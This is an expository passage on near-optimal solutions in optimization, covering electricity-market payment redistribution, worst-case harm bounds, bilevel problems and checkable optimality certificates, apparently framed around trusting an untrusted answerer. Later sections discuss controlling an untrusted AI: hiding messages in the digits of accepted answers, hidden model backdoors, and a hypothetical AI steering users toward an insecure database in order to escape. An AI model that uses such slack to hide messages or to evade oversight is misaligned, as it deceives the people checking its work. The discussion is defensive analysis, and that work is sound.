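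Flexible stations with low fixed costs, which often run for only a few hours a year, tended to see the biggest swings for their size. On a very hot day, the operator may choose between starting such a station for an hour or two and starting a slower one earlier. If the operator picks the slower one, the flexible station can lose much of its income for the year. Sioshansi and Tignor worry that this discourages people from building flexible stations, which a grid needs more as it adds wind and solar power.

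The study's dollar figures are illustrative, since it used the offers from a single day in February for the whole year, and real owners would have changed theirs. Its model also kept demand fixed. When Sioshansi and Tignor let consumers respond to prices, price differences between schedules shrank considerably. Even a weak response reduced the largest gap in the general price level from about 130 dollars per megawatt-hour to 26.

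### Owners' responses

An owner who learned that another accepted schedule would have paid him more might complain that the operator's choice was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which US courts can overturn official decisions. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) wrote in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* that they knew of no case where anyone had argued this. They weren't sure whether this was because such a claim would fail or because owners don't know what they would have earned under the true optimum. The second explanation seems plausible, since the operator itself often doesn't know the optimum.

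Owners can also avoid the operator's choice by committing their own stations, which means telling the operator that a station will run regardless. According to the same paper, owners did this in about 41% of offers in PJM, and such stations made up 78% of the committed resources in MISO, a neighbouring market. An owner who fears being left out of a schedule by chance has a reason to do this, though many of these owners probably had other reasons, such as complicated equipment that the operator's model represents badly. When owners commit their own stations, the operator can no longer choose the cheapest combination.

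### A tie worth 500 dollars

*Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, gives a small example in which payments can differ even between schedules that are exactly equally good. The example has fifteen power stations of three types.

| Type | Number | Possible output of each station | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | exactly 25 MWh or nothing | 15 dollars |
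| 2 | 5 | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | 10 dollars |
| 3 | 5 | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | 25 dollars |

Demand for one hour is 225 megawatt-hours plus a tiny extra amount. The five type 2 stations are the cheapest, so they run at full output and supply 125. Four of the five type 1 stations supply the other 100. The fifth would add another 25, far more than is needed, so it stays off and a type 3 station supplies the tiny extra amount. Any of the five type 1 stations can be the one that stays off, so there are five optimal schedules, each costing about 2,750 dollars.

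One more megawatt-hour would have to come from a type 3 station, so the price is 25 dollars. Each type 1 station that runs earns 10 dollars on each of its 25 megawatt-hours, or 250 dollars, and the one that stays off earns nothing. An answerer that chooses among the optimal schedules could therefore decide which type 1 station earns nothing. If the operator switches from one optimal schedule to another, one station loses 250 dollars and another gains 250. Eldridge and colleagues add up the absolute changes for all stations and for consumers and call the sum the payment redistribution, which here is 500 dollars.

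Identical stations also exist in real markets. In the simplified New England problem, Sioshansi and colleagues found two with the same costs and limits. Both ran in the optimal schedule, but in each of the five earlier schedules the solver found, one ran while the other stood idle. But according to slides from NREL, a US national laboratory for renewable energy, identical units tend to be on the same site and have the same owner or operator. In that case, the way a tie between them is broken may only change which of the owner's units earns the money.

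### Setting prices without looking at the schedule

The 500 dollars change hands only because of how the operator sets the price. Suppose that it calculates the price as if type 1 stations could run at any output, like the others. The cheapest source of the tiny extra amount is then a fraction of the fifth type 1 station, so the price is 15 dollars. At that price, a type 1 station earns nothing when it runs and nothing when it doesn't, and its owner has no reason to care which of the five schedules the operator adopts. The actual schedule hasn't changed: four type 1 stations run, each at full output. (The type 3 station gets a small make-whole payment because its costs are above the price.)

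Eldridge and colleagues tested four such pricing rules on a larger scale:

- The Restricted rule, the standard one, keeps each station on or off as in the accepted schedule and takes the cost of one more megawatt-hour.
- The Partial Dispatchable rule treats the stations that are running as if they could be partly on, and keeps the others off.
- The Tight Dispatchable rule treats every station as if it could be partly on, whether or not it is in the schedule. It adds constraints that keep this imaginary problem as close as possible to the real one.
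- The Loose Dispatchable rule does the same with weaker constraints.

They applied the rules to twelve versions of a standard test system with 96 stations and four versions of the PJM market with about 1,000 stations. The solver ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each. They kept the 235 schedules it found along the way that were within 0.1% of the optimum, 164 for the smaller system and 71 for PJM. For each schedule, they compared payments with those under the best schedule known. The table gives the average payment redistribution as a percentage of the cost of running the system.

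| Pricing rule | Prices depend on the accepted schedule | 96 stations | PJM, about 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | yes | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Partial Dispatchable | yes | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Tight Dispatchable | no | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Loose Dispatchable | no | 2.28% | 0.02% |

Under the standard rule, choosing among schedules that differ in cost by less than 0.1% redistributed payments worth an average of 10.1% of the total cost in the smaller system. Under the Tight Dispatchable rule, the average was roughly a hundredth of that. The Partial Dispatchable rule, which like the Tight Dispatchable rule goes beyond the cost of one more megawatt-hour, was worse than the standard rule in one set of cases and better in the other. Whether prices depend on the schedule at all seems to matter more than whether they go beyond that cost.

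Eldridge and O'Neill reported similar results in slides from 2018. Over the first 50 alternative schedules for their PJM model, transfers under the standard rule averaged 4.5% of cost, with a maximum of 18%. Under a rule much like the Tight Dispatchable one, they averaged 0.19%, with a maximum of 0.37%. A third rule, which relaxed only the stations in the schedule, produced one transfer larger than the total cost of running the system.

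### Why the redistribution has a limit

Eldridge and colleagues also prove a limit on the redistribution, which holds for any pricing rule that relaxes the on-or-off decisions of all stations. Let z be the cost of the accepted schedule, L the proven lower bound on the cost of any schedule, and R the lowest cost in the imaginary problem in which stations can be partly on. Then

payment redistribution ≤ 2(z − L) + 4(z − R).

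The first bracket is the optimality gap. The second is the integrality gap, which measures how much the schedule costs beyond the imaginary one.

The proof starts from the fact that prices are the same for every accepted schedule. At those prices, the most profit a station could make doesn't depend on what the operator tells it to do. If the operator's schedule earns the station less than that, the difference is its lost opportunity cost. If the operator paid every station its full lost opportunity cost, each station would earn the same under every schedule, and only the consumers' bill would change, by exactly the difference in cost between the schedules.

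In practice, operators pay only part of a station's lost opportunity cost, such as the make-whole payment. The station's profit can therefore vary, but by no more than the unpaid part. The lost opportunity costs of all stations add up to at most z − R. The total change in the stations' profits between two schedules is therefore at most the sum of the lost opportunity costs under both. The same limit applies to the change in the consumers' bill. Adding the two limits gives the factors of 2 and 4.

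In the small example, the five schedules cost the same, so the optimality gap is zero. At a price of 25 dollars, the only lost opportunity cost is the 250 dollars that the idle type 1 station could have earned. By the same argument, which works for any price that stays the same across schedules, the redistribution can be at most four times that amount, or 1,000 dollars. The actual redistribution is 500 dollars. At a price of 15 dollars, the lost opportunity cost and the limit are both practically zero.

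For the 96-station system, the integrality gap under the Tight Dispatchable rule averaged 0.28%. With an optimality gap of 0.1%, the formula limits redistribution to about 1.3% of cost. Eldridge and colleagues measured redistribution of at most about a tenth of that limit. Under the Loose Dispatchable rule, the integrality gap averaged about 30%, which makes the limit larger than the total cost and therefore of no practical use. The average redistribution they measured under this rule was only 2.28%.

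This result matters beyond electricity because it shows how to make the answerer's choice matter less without removing it. The operator can solve a linear program to compute the prices from the offers alone, before it sees any schedule. An answerer who then picks one of the accepted schedules can't influence the prices and has little control over who earns what. A school could do something similar by making sure that every child it turns away gets a place at another school that the family likes just as much. It would then matter much less which of the four full intakes the answerer picked.

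One drawback of the approach is that the imaginary problem must closely approximate the real one, which Eldridge and colleagues note gets harder as the model includes more detail, such as stations that can switch between several modes. Prices that ignore the schedule can also leave owners wanting to depart from it. The owner of an idle station may see a price at which they would like to run it, and the operator then has to pay them, penalize them or rely on their cooperation. Paying full lost opportunity costs would remove the incentive to depart from the schedule, but consumers might reasonably object to paying stations that produce nothing, and owners might distort their offers to collect more. However, owners also have a reason to distort their offers under standard pricing. In the small example, Eldridge and colleagues calculate that strategic behaviour would raise the expected cost by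 1.4% under the Restricted and Partial Dispatchable rules and not at all under the other two.

The choice of pricing rule also helps some people and hurts others. In the small example, a price of 15 dollars instead of 25 cuts the consumers' bill from 5,625 to 3,375 dollars, and each type 2 station earns 125 dollars instead of 375. But the operator chooses the pricing rule once and in public, while an answerer would choose a schedule every day, perhaps without anyone noticing.

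The limit applies to the total redistribution, most of which could still fall on one small station, for which 1% of the system's cost is a very large sum. It also covers only money that passes through the market, not effects such as which town gets the smoke when one coal-fired station runs instead of another.

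## Bounding what an answerer with its own aims could do

The limit on payment redistribution in electricity markets would hold even if the operator chose its schedule to move as much money as possible. A recipient can look for a similar limit in any problem where she can quantify the harm an answer would do, such as the tonnes of pollution a plan causes, the money it sends to a particular owner or the number of children it turns away. The worst-case harm, written H(ε), is the largest harm that any feasible answer within ε of the optimum can do. An answerer whose aims were directly opposed to the recipient's would choose an answer that does this much harm. No other answerer can do more, so she doesn't need to know what it wants.

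H(ε) is defined relative to the true optimum. If the checker has only a lower bound on the cost, it accepts fewer answers, so H(ε) is still an upper bound on what the answerer could do.

The recipient can compute H(ε) with the range method, using harm as the quantity of interest. In the example of the buyer who chooses between supplier W at 50 euros a unit and supplier S at 51, harm could be the number of units bought from S. H is then 50 at a tolerance of 1% and 100 at 2%.

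### How the worst case grows with the tolerance

Every answer within 1% of the optimum is also within 2% of it, so loosening the tolerance can only add accepted answers. The worst accepted answer therefore never becomes less harmful, and H(ε) never falls as ε grows, whatever the kind of problem. Yu (2026) proves this in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*, and also proves that the best accepted answer never gets worse for the recipient. The gap between the best and worst accepted answers can therefore only widen or stay the same.

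For a linear program with a linear measure of harm, one can also say something about the speed of the growth. Suppose that plan A does the most harm possible with no tolerance and plan B does the most harm possible with tolerance ε. Now carry out half of each plan. The blend satisfies all the constraints, costs at most ε/2 more than the optimum, and does the average of the two harms. The worst plan within ε/2 must do at least that much, so

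H(ε/2) ≥ ½ H(0) + ½ H(ε).

Halving the tolerance thus removes at most half of the harm that the tolerance adds. The same argument works for unequal blends, so H is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the tolerance grows. The lecture notes *Introduction to Linear and Combinatorial Optimization* prove the general result that the lowest cost of a linear program is a convex function of the limits in its constraints. This result applies here because the tolerance enters only as a limit on cost, and H is concave instead of convex because finding the worst case means maximizing harm instead of minimizing cost.

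Tightening the tolerance cannot bring the worst case below H(0). Suppose the buyer has a third supplier, V, which also charges 50 euros, and that each unit causes no pollution if it comes from W, one kilogram if it comes from V and two if it comes from S. With no tolerance, the answerer can buy everything from V, which causes 100 kilograms. Each euro of tolerance lets it move one unit from V to S, which adds a kilogram. The worst case is 125 kilograms at a tolerance of 0.5%, 150 at 1%, and 200 at 2% or more, when the whole order comes from S. Tightening the check from 4% to 2% therefore does not lower the worst case, and removing the tolerance entirely only halves it.

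Because the curve is concave, the first small increase in tolerance allows at least as much additional harm as any later increase of the same size. In the European electricity model, too, the additional room shrinks as the tolerance rises.

When the cost curve is smooth, tightening the tolerance helps even less. Suppose a haulier's depot costs 1,000 euros a day to run at the best spot along a road, plus d² euros if it stands d kilometres away. The closer the depot is to a nearby village, the more the village suffers from the lorries. A tolerance of 1% allows 10 extra euros, so an answerer can move the depot about 3.2 kilometres towards the village. At 0.5% it can move it 2.2 kilometres. The haulier has to cut the tolerance to a quarter to halve the distance, and to a hundredth to reduce the distance to a tenth. More generally, Yu proves that if there is a single optimum and the cost rises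 at least in proportion to the square of the distance from it, the gap between the best and worst accepted outcomes is at most a constant times √ε.

### Problems with whole numbers

The blending argument fails for integer programs because the answerer can't carry out half of each plan. H still never falls as the tolerance grows, but it can jump. Suppose S now sells the buyer either the full 100 units or nothing.

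| Tolerance | Units S can supply if it sells any amount | Units S can supply if it sells all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 0 |
| 1% | 50 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 95 | 0 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 100 | 100 |

Halving the tolerance from 4% to 2% leaves the harm in the last column unchanged, but cutting it further to 1.9% removes all of it. *Lipschitz Continuity of the Value Function in Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems* (2016) attributes such jumps to a feasible set made of separate pieces, some of which vanish when a parameter changes. Here the accepted set at 2% consists of two separate plans, one of which is no longer accepted at 1.9%.

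Many problems combine whole-number decisions with continuous ones, such as which power stations run and how much each produces. Fixing the whole-number decisions leaves a linear program, so each combination of them has its own concave curve of worst-case harm, which begins at the smallest tolerance that allows that combination. At each tolerance, H is the highest of these curves, and it jumps wherever a new curve begins above the others. *On the Relationship Between the Value Function and the Efficient Frontier* (2023) similarly describes the lowest cost of such problems as the minimum of finitely many pieces that come from linear programs.

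When a problem has only whole numbers, some of the regular pattern remains. Suppose S sells crates, each of which adds 3 euros to the bill. The worst case then rises in steps, by one crate every 3 euros, but its values at every third euro lie on a straight line. *Value Functions of Separable Convex Integer Programs are Periodically Convex* (2026) proves more generally that the lowest cost is convex again if one compares only limits that leave the same remainder when divided by a whole number M, which depends on the coefficients of the constraints. For a real schedule with thousands of different costs, M is presumably too large for this to help.

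The New England schedules from the previous section are consistent with the rule that worst-case harm never falls as the tolerance grows. Of the two schedules that a solver happened to find, schedule 34 was much closer to the optimum than schedule 17 but disturbed the average station's income far more. The rule concerns the worst accepted schedule, and a tolerance that admits schedule 17 also admits schedule 34, so the worst case at the wider tolerance is at least as bad as schedule 34.

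A single schedule can therefore give a lower bound on H. Here harm means the largest change in any one station's surplus, in dollars per megawatt-hour. Schedule 20 changed one station's surplus by 5.61 dollars and was 0.062% short of the optimum, so H is at least 5.61 at every tolerance above 0.062%. Tightening the tolerance from 1.2% to 0.07% would have ruled out the first eighteen schedules, but the worst case would still have been at least 5.61 dollars.

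To get a limit in the other direction, the recipient can let the whole-number variables take fractional values. This makes the problem easier and only adds answers, so its worst case is at least as bad as the real one. Suppose a hospital pays 100 euros if Ann works the day shift and Ben the night shift, and 102 if they swap, and that the swap would harm a patient. At a tolerance of 1%, the swap is too expensive, so the true worst case is no harm. The easier problem also allows a plan in which they each work half of both shifts, which costs 101 euros, so it gives a valid but overly pessimistic limit of half the harm.

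The hospital example also shows why the worst case can be harder to compute than the optimum. Some problems, such as matching workers to shifts at the lowest cost, are easy because they have whole-number solutions even when treated as linear programs. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, point out that the limit on cost added to find the worst case can remove this property.

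### Planning for the worst reply

Bilevel optimization studies problems in which one party, the leader, makes a decision and another, the follower, replies by solving its own optimization problem. For instance, a planner who sets road tolls is a leader, and the drivers who look for the cheapest route are followers. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader's problem isn't well defined until someone specifies which one the follower will choose.

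*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) sets out the two usual conventions for choosing among a follower's optimal replies. In the optimistic approach, the follower picks the one that suits the leader best, and in the pessimistic approach, the one that harms the leader most. A recipient who distrusts her answerer is a pessimistic leader, who settles the problem and the tolerance before the answerer replies. An ordinary follower wants to minimize its own objective and is indifferent only between ties, while an answerer may care only about things the checker ignores. The mathematics is still the same, because the check confines both to the same set of replies.

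*Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2013) studies problems in which the leader's constraints must hold for every optimal reply by the follower. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) extends the requirement to every reply within a tolerance of the follower's optimum. In one of its examples, the leader wants to keep x as small as possible but needs y to be at least 1 − x/10. The follower chooses the largest y it can, up to 1 + x/10. If the follower always reaches its maximum, x = 0 is enough, since the follower delivers 1 and the leader needs 1. If the follower may fall short by 0.1, it could deliver only 0.9 at x = 0. The leader must then raise x to 0.5, where the follower delivers at least 0.95 and the leader needs 0.95.

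When the follower's problem is a linear program, the leader can prove that a decision is safe by finding, for each of her constraints, a set of multipliers that proves no near-optimal reply can break it. For example, the buyer used the multipliers 1 and 50 to prove that S can supply at most half the order at a tolerance of 1%. The same subtraction gives s ≤ 5,000ε for every tolerance ε, so a buyer who can accept at most 20 units from S needs a tolerance no larger than 0.4%. Besançon and colleagues define a similar quantity, the largest tolerance at which the leader still has any acceptable decision.

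They also tested how often ordinary solutions survive a follower that is slightly off its optimum. They took 100 problems based on a public library, solved each on the assumption that the follower replies optimally and favours the leader where it has a choice, and then let the follower deviate. At the smallest deviation, about 1% of its objective value, the follower could break at least one of the leader's constraints in 57 of the 100 problems. The problems were random, and the researchers created the leader's constraints by moving some of the follower's to her, so the proportion is weak evidence about real problems. The test does show that a decision that is safe against exact replies may be unsafe against slightly inexact ones.

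In those problems where the leader could get protection, it usually made her objective value only slightly worse. But it wasn't always available. In a separate set of 1,000 small random problems, 366 had no solution at the smallest tolerance and 676 had none at the largest. Protected problems also took much longer to solve. Those based on the library had only 20 constraints besides the requirement that quantities not be negative, but a laptop took an average of 15 minutes to solve the ones it could.

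Such calculations are hard because the leader has to find the follower's optimum, then the near-optimal reply that is worst for the leader, and then the decision that makes that reply least harmful. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic version as in effect a three-level problem. A recipient who has fixed her problem and her tolerance needs only the first two steps, which for a linear program means solving it twice.

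The third step matters if she can still change the problem. In an example from Yu, a planner sets tolls on two parallel roads and wants traffic to use both. If the planner assumes that drivers will cooperate, the best tolls make the two routes cost exactly the same, because drivers will use both only if the costs are equal. But then any split is optimal for the drivers, including everyone taking the same road. At these tolls the planner's cost is 0.382 in the best case and 0.864 higher in the worst. Lowering one toll from 1.40 to 1.20 raises the best-case cost only to 0.391 and reduces the gap between best and worst to 0.449.

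Because computers round numbers, checkers often also allow small violations of the constraints, which an answerer can exploit. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) constructs an example in which a follower has no choice if it must satisfy its constraints exactly. If it may violate them by as little as 2 to the power of −2ⁿ⁻¹, where n sets the size of the example, it can choose to help or hurt the leader, and the leader's best decision depends on which it does. For n = 6 the critical violation is about 2 in 10 billion, while commercial solvers commonly permit one in a million. The example is contrived and its constraints aren't linear, but it shows that a recipient can't assume a tiny violation has a tiny effect.

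### Purposeful use of the choice

In some fields, people already use the choice that a check leaves. One harmless use is to sign a design. Suppose a chip designer must assign each of a circuit's variables to a storage slot, and certain pairs can't share one. This is graph colouring, with the slots as colours. Before solving the problem, the designer uses a secret key to pick 100 more pairs that can't share a slot either. Any solution to this stricter problem also solves the original one. If somebody later copies the chip, the designer reveals the key and shows that all 100 pairs have different slots. With ten equally common slots, that would happen by chance about once in 38,000 cases. Researchers developed methods like this in the late 1990s to protect chip designs from copying, and found that the signature usually reduced quality only slightly.

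The same channel can carry any message. An answerer that can choose among N answers within a tolerance can convey log₂ N bits to someone who knows the code. In the example of the buyer who could get 50 units from any 50 of 100 small farms, the answerer had about 10²⁹ choices. That is enough for a 96-bit message, or twelve characters of ordinary text, and none of the ranges would show anything unusual.

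Traders can exploit tolerances on blockchain exchanges, where pending orders are often public for a few seconds. A trader who wants to buy tokens for 10,000 dollars states a tolerance, for example that she will accept up to 1% fewer tokens than the current price implies. Another trader sees the order and buys first, which pushes the price up until she gets exactly 1% fewer tokens. He then sells at the higher price, completing what is called a sandwich trade. The exchange's program checks only that her limit holds, so her order goes through and she loses about 100 dollars. Ordinary price movements would sometimes have gone in her favour, but the sandwich trader pushes her to the edge of the tolerance, which is the worst case to expect from an answerer with opposed aims. She has some protection because he pays fees on both of his trades, so a small enough order or a tight enough tolerance isn't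 worth attacking.

Machine learning is a third example, because training a model also means searching for one whose error is low enough. If two models each misjudge 10% of 1,000 loan applicants, they can disagree about as many as 200 people, and a bank that checks only the error rate can't tell them apart. The trainer could pick the model that turns down a particular applicant. They could also hide a backdoor, meaning a secret change to an input that flips the model's decision. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor so well that nobody has a practical way to find it using only the model's inputs and outputs.

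In these cases, people made the choice and wrote the software that carried it out. The cases show that the freedom a check leaves can be used, sometimes profitably, but not that an AI system would use it for its own aims.

### Are harmful answers rare?

The worst accepted answer may be extremely unusual among the accepted answers. *How to safely use an optimizer*, a blog post about getting useful work from a powerful but untrusted AI, considers a user who is content with any answer that scores well enough. Some of the passing answers are dangerous because the AI has also optimized them for a hidden goal. The post argues that such answers must be rare, since a plan to take over the world is incredibly difficult to devise and few passing answers will happen to contain one. If so, a random choice among the passing answers would almost certainly be safe, and the post proposes a way to approximate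 one.

Making harmful answers rarer does not reduce H(ε), because an answerer with its own aims needs only one. Suppose that one person owns 50 of the buyer's 100 small farms. Only one of the roughly 10²⁹ choices gives that person all 50 units. A random choice would give the owner about 25, but an answerer that favoured the owner would pick the one that gives all 50. Rarity helps only if the recipient can have the choice made at random instead of by the answerer.

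In the comments, the writer Gwern disputed the assumption that harmful plans are rare. He thinks the post worries about harmful things an AI might put into a plan and overlooks what it might leave out. He considers harmful omissions the larger danger, and not rare, because computer systems are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them. In his example, a user asks an AI dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, reads every version and finds nothing suspicious. But the plan stores its data in databases without changing their default passwords, and the next day the AI's own code is all over the internet.

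The author replied that this is ordinary security, which is much easier when the opponent isn't superintelligent, and that the user could have kept the computer offline. A footnote in the post adds the condition that most of the passing answers must be safe, and the author admitted that this condition should have been more prominent.

Gwern then argued that even a tiny amount of freedom is dangerous when so many ordinary answers are unsafe. In his example, the AI can make one unnoticed choice between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. Either would do the job, but he says MongoDB long shipped with insecure default settings. An AI that wanted to escape would recommend MongoDB every time, giving truthful reasons, and make a possible leak nearly certain.

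Another commenter objected that this AI has much more freedom than Gwern allows it. In the post's scheme, chance might leave the AI two complete plans to choose between, with no reason to expect them to differ in the detail that matters. An AI that can settle the most important detail and keep everything else as it likes is choosing from a far larger set. The author agreed, and the objection seems right. Gwern's broader point still holds, because if half of all good plans use the insecure database, both remaining plans will use it in about a quarter of cases without the AI doing anything.

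How far rarity protects a recipient therefore depends on the task. The author's best case is a backdoor that works only through a particular flaw in another program, because very few correct programs would contain such a backdoor by accident. The school is at the other extreme, since two of the four full intakes leave out pupil A. Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare in the most ambitious projects, because these tend to involve technology that could be used to take over the world.

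For some problems, a recipient can estimate the proportion of near-optimal answers that are harmful by sampling them. Pedersen and colleagues drew 500,000 samples from the near-optimal designs of their European electricity model, and a planner could count the harmful ones. But she would have to recognize the harm, and in Gwern's example the user read every plan and missed it.

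## Requiring a proven exact optimum

The most direct way to reduce an answerer's choice is to set the tolerance to zero and accept only an optimal answer. This leaves the answerer no choice unless several answers tie for the optimum, a case the next section covers. With zero tolerance, a lower bound slightly below the answer's objective value is no longer enough, and somebody has to prove a bound equal to that value.

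### A proof for the two-supplier order

For linear programs, such a proof always exists and is short. The buyer needs 100 units, and W charges 50 euros a unit and S charges 51. Suppose the answerer proposes buying everything from W for 5,000 euros and gives the number 50 as proof. The checker treats 50 as a price per unit and confirms that neither supplier charges less. Every plan must buy 100 units, so every plan costs at least 100 × 50 = 5,000 euros. The proposed plan costs exactly that, so it is optimal.

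The number 50 solves the dual problem, which here is to find the highest unit price that no supplier undercuts. A price of 49 is valid but proves only that the bill is at least 4,900 euros. A price of 51 proves nothing because W charges less. Whenever a linear program has an optimum, some dual solution has exactly the same value. The certificate contains one multiplier for each constraint. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check it grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers.

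The answerer has no choice left, because even one unit from S makes the plan fail.

### Proof by cases

For integer programs, the dual solution often can't prove that the best plan is optimal. Suppose W sells only crates of 30 units for 1,500 euros, S still sells single units for 51, and the buyer needs at least 100 units. The best plan is three crates and 10 units from S, for 5,010 euros. If she could buy a third of a crate, 3⅓ crates would supply the 100 units for 5,000 euros, so no dual solution can prove a lower bound above 5,000.

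A solver closes the remaining gap of 10 euros by splitting the problem into two cases:

- With four crates or more, the bill is at least 6,000 euros.
- With three crates or fewer, the checker values the 100 units at S's price, which makes 5,100 euros. Each crate costs 30 euros less than its contents would cost at S, so three crates save at most 90 euros, and the bill is at least 5,010.

Each case is a linear program with its own multipliers. Since the number of crates must be whole, the two cases cover every possible plan, and together they prove that 5,010 is optimal. This method is called branch and bound. The tree of cases a solver works through to find the best answer also proves that nothing better exists, provided the solver records the multipliers for each case it drops.

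The tree can be extremely large. Suppose a lift can carry 101 kilos, and someone wants to load as much weight as possible from 101 parcels of 2 kilos each. The best load is 50 parcels, or 100 kilos. If parcels could be split, 50½ of them would fill the lift. A solver that decides on one parcel at a time, in or out, can still reach 101 kilos with a split parcel until it has decided on at least 51 of them. Its tree therefore has at least 2⁵¹ cases, which is more than two million billion. (This is a variant of an example that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974.)

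A person sees the answer at once, because parcels of 2 kilos can't add up to an odd number. A solver can reach the same answer by rounding. The number of parcels is at most 50.5 and must be whole, so it is at most 50. Such steps make many proofs much shorter. But nobody knows a method that gives short proofs for every integer program, and most researchers believe that none exists.

### Certificates that a program can check

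Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, splits a claim of optimality into two parts, that an answer with a certain value exists and that nothing better exists. The answer itself demonstrates the first part, but the recipient often has to trust the solver for the second. Solvers are large programs with bugs, and most round their numbers. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, pointed out that even solvers that calculate exactly can contain programming errors. They proposed VIPR, a file format for proofs that a separate and much simpler program can check.

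A VIPR file contains the problem, an optimal answer, the claimed bounds and a list of derivation steps. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the three kinds of step the format allows. The first adds up constraints with multipliers, as in the proof for the two suppliers. The second rounds, as with the parcels. The third splits the problem into cases and joins them again, as with the crates. SCIP, an open-source solver, can now write such a file while solving a problem. Writing the file and checking it each take no longer than solving the problem.

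These files can become very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports a proof of one case of a conjecture about families of sets. Earlier researchers had solved this case without producing a certificate, because they expected the file to exceed a terabyte. The new proof divides the problem into 38 parts with a VIPR file for each, and the official checker validated all of them in 1,970 seconds of computing time. The argument that the 38 parts cover the whole problem does not yet have a certificate.

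A second format, VeriPB, serves problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. When the solver finds an answer, it adds a constraint that any further answer must be strictly better. It then derives a contradiction from the constraints, which proves that no better answer exists (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026, *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*). One program translates the proof into a simpler form, and a second program, itself formally proven correct, checks the translated proof.

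Koops, Le Berre and colleagues measured the overhead of writing and checking proofs in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*. For RoundingSat, a leading pseudo-Boolean solver, writing the proof added a median of 2.7% to the solving time. Checking took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving, and 19 times as long in the worst case. The checkers ran out of memory or disk space on 10 of the 555 problems that RoundingSat had solved.

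The French computing laboratory CRIL publishes the results of a yearly contest for such solvers. In its *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (2026), each solver had an hour for each of 585 optimization problems. The best certifying solver proved 304 optima that the checkers confirmed, and it found 308 when it didn't have to write proofs. All the solvers combined settled only 444 of the problems, including 19 that have no feasible answer. A recipient who insisted on a proven optimum would have had no answer to the other 141 within the hour.

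Pandey gives an example with no proof of optimality. Since 2001, researchers have reduced the smallest known circuit for one step of the AES encryption standard from 108 gates to 88. The latest record came from work with OpenAI's models. The best published lower bound is an elementary one of 32 gates, so 88 may be the optimum or far from it. For much smaller circuits, Pandey certified 121 optimal results, 111 of them with a proof file and the other ten by a simple count. The median proof file was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

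A valid certificate proves a result only for the problem written in its file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes about VIPR. An untrusted answerer could send a valid proof for a slightly different problem, so the recipient has to supply the problem statement herself or compare the one in the file with her own.

Presolving, in which a solver simplifies a problem before solving it, needs the same care. SCIP's certificate covers the simplified problem. SCIP also certifies that the final answer is feasible for the original problem, but a faulty simplification could have removed a better answer. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) uses VeriPB to certify the simplifications too, for problems with only 0–1 variables.

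### What ordinary solvers call optimal

Most solvers report an answer as optimal once it is close enough to the optimum. CPLEX, a commercial solver, stopped by default at a gap of 0.01% when Sioshansi and Tignor used it for their study, and Gurobi has long had the same default. If the order for 100 units belongs to a project that costs 100,000 euros in total, this default allows 10 extra euros, so a solver could buy 10 units from S and still report the plan as optimal. A recipient who wants the exact optimum has to set the gap to zero.

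Even then, ordinary solvers tolerate small violations of the constraints. Gurobi has long treated a variable as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Suppose a new supplier charges 45 euros a unit but requires a contract that costs 2,000 euros. The buyer's model has a variable y that is 1 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't, and it limits purchases from this supplier to 1,000,000 times y. A solver can set y to 0.00001, which counts as 0. The model then permits 10 units from the new supplier and includes only 2 cents for the contract. The plan appears to cost 4,950.02 euros, less than the true optimum of 5,000, but she can't carry it out. A limit of 100 times y would have served her just as well and allowed only a thousandth of a unit.

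Small tolerances also let the answerer choose the last digits of every number. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so if a value near 1 can move by a millionth without failing the check, the answerer can choose among more than four billion versions of it. Each such value can carry 32 bits, so a plan with 1,000 of them could hide about 4,000 characters of text.

Exact arithmetic removes this freedom. The checker stores numbers as fractions and allows no violations, so if the optimum is unique, every digit is fixed. The checker only multiplies and adds, but the solver has to do far more computation. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) describes how solvers avoid most of that work. In the two-supplier problem, fast approximate arithmetic might give a multiplier of 50.0000001, which gives no valid bound because it is above W's price.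 The solver can lower it to 49.9999999, which is valid and proves a bound of 4,999.99999 euros. Such a bound is enough to drop most cases in a tree, and the solver calculates exactly only for the others.

Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with two versions that use ordinary arithmetic, on a public set of test problems with a two-hour limit per run.

| Version of SCIP | Runs solved to optimality | Average time on the 153 runs that all three solved |
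|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 seconds |
| Ordinary arithmetic, same features as exact mode | 235 | 223 seconds |
| Ordinary arithmetic, all features | 342 | 118 seconds |

They put the slowdown at three to four times when both solvers use the same features, and about ten times compared with ordinary SCIP. The slowdown may shrink, because much of the difference comes from techniques that nobody has yet adapted to exact arithmetic.

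### Several proofs of the same optimum

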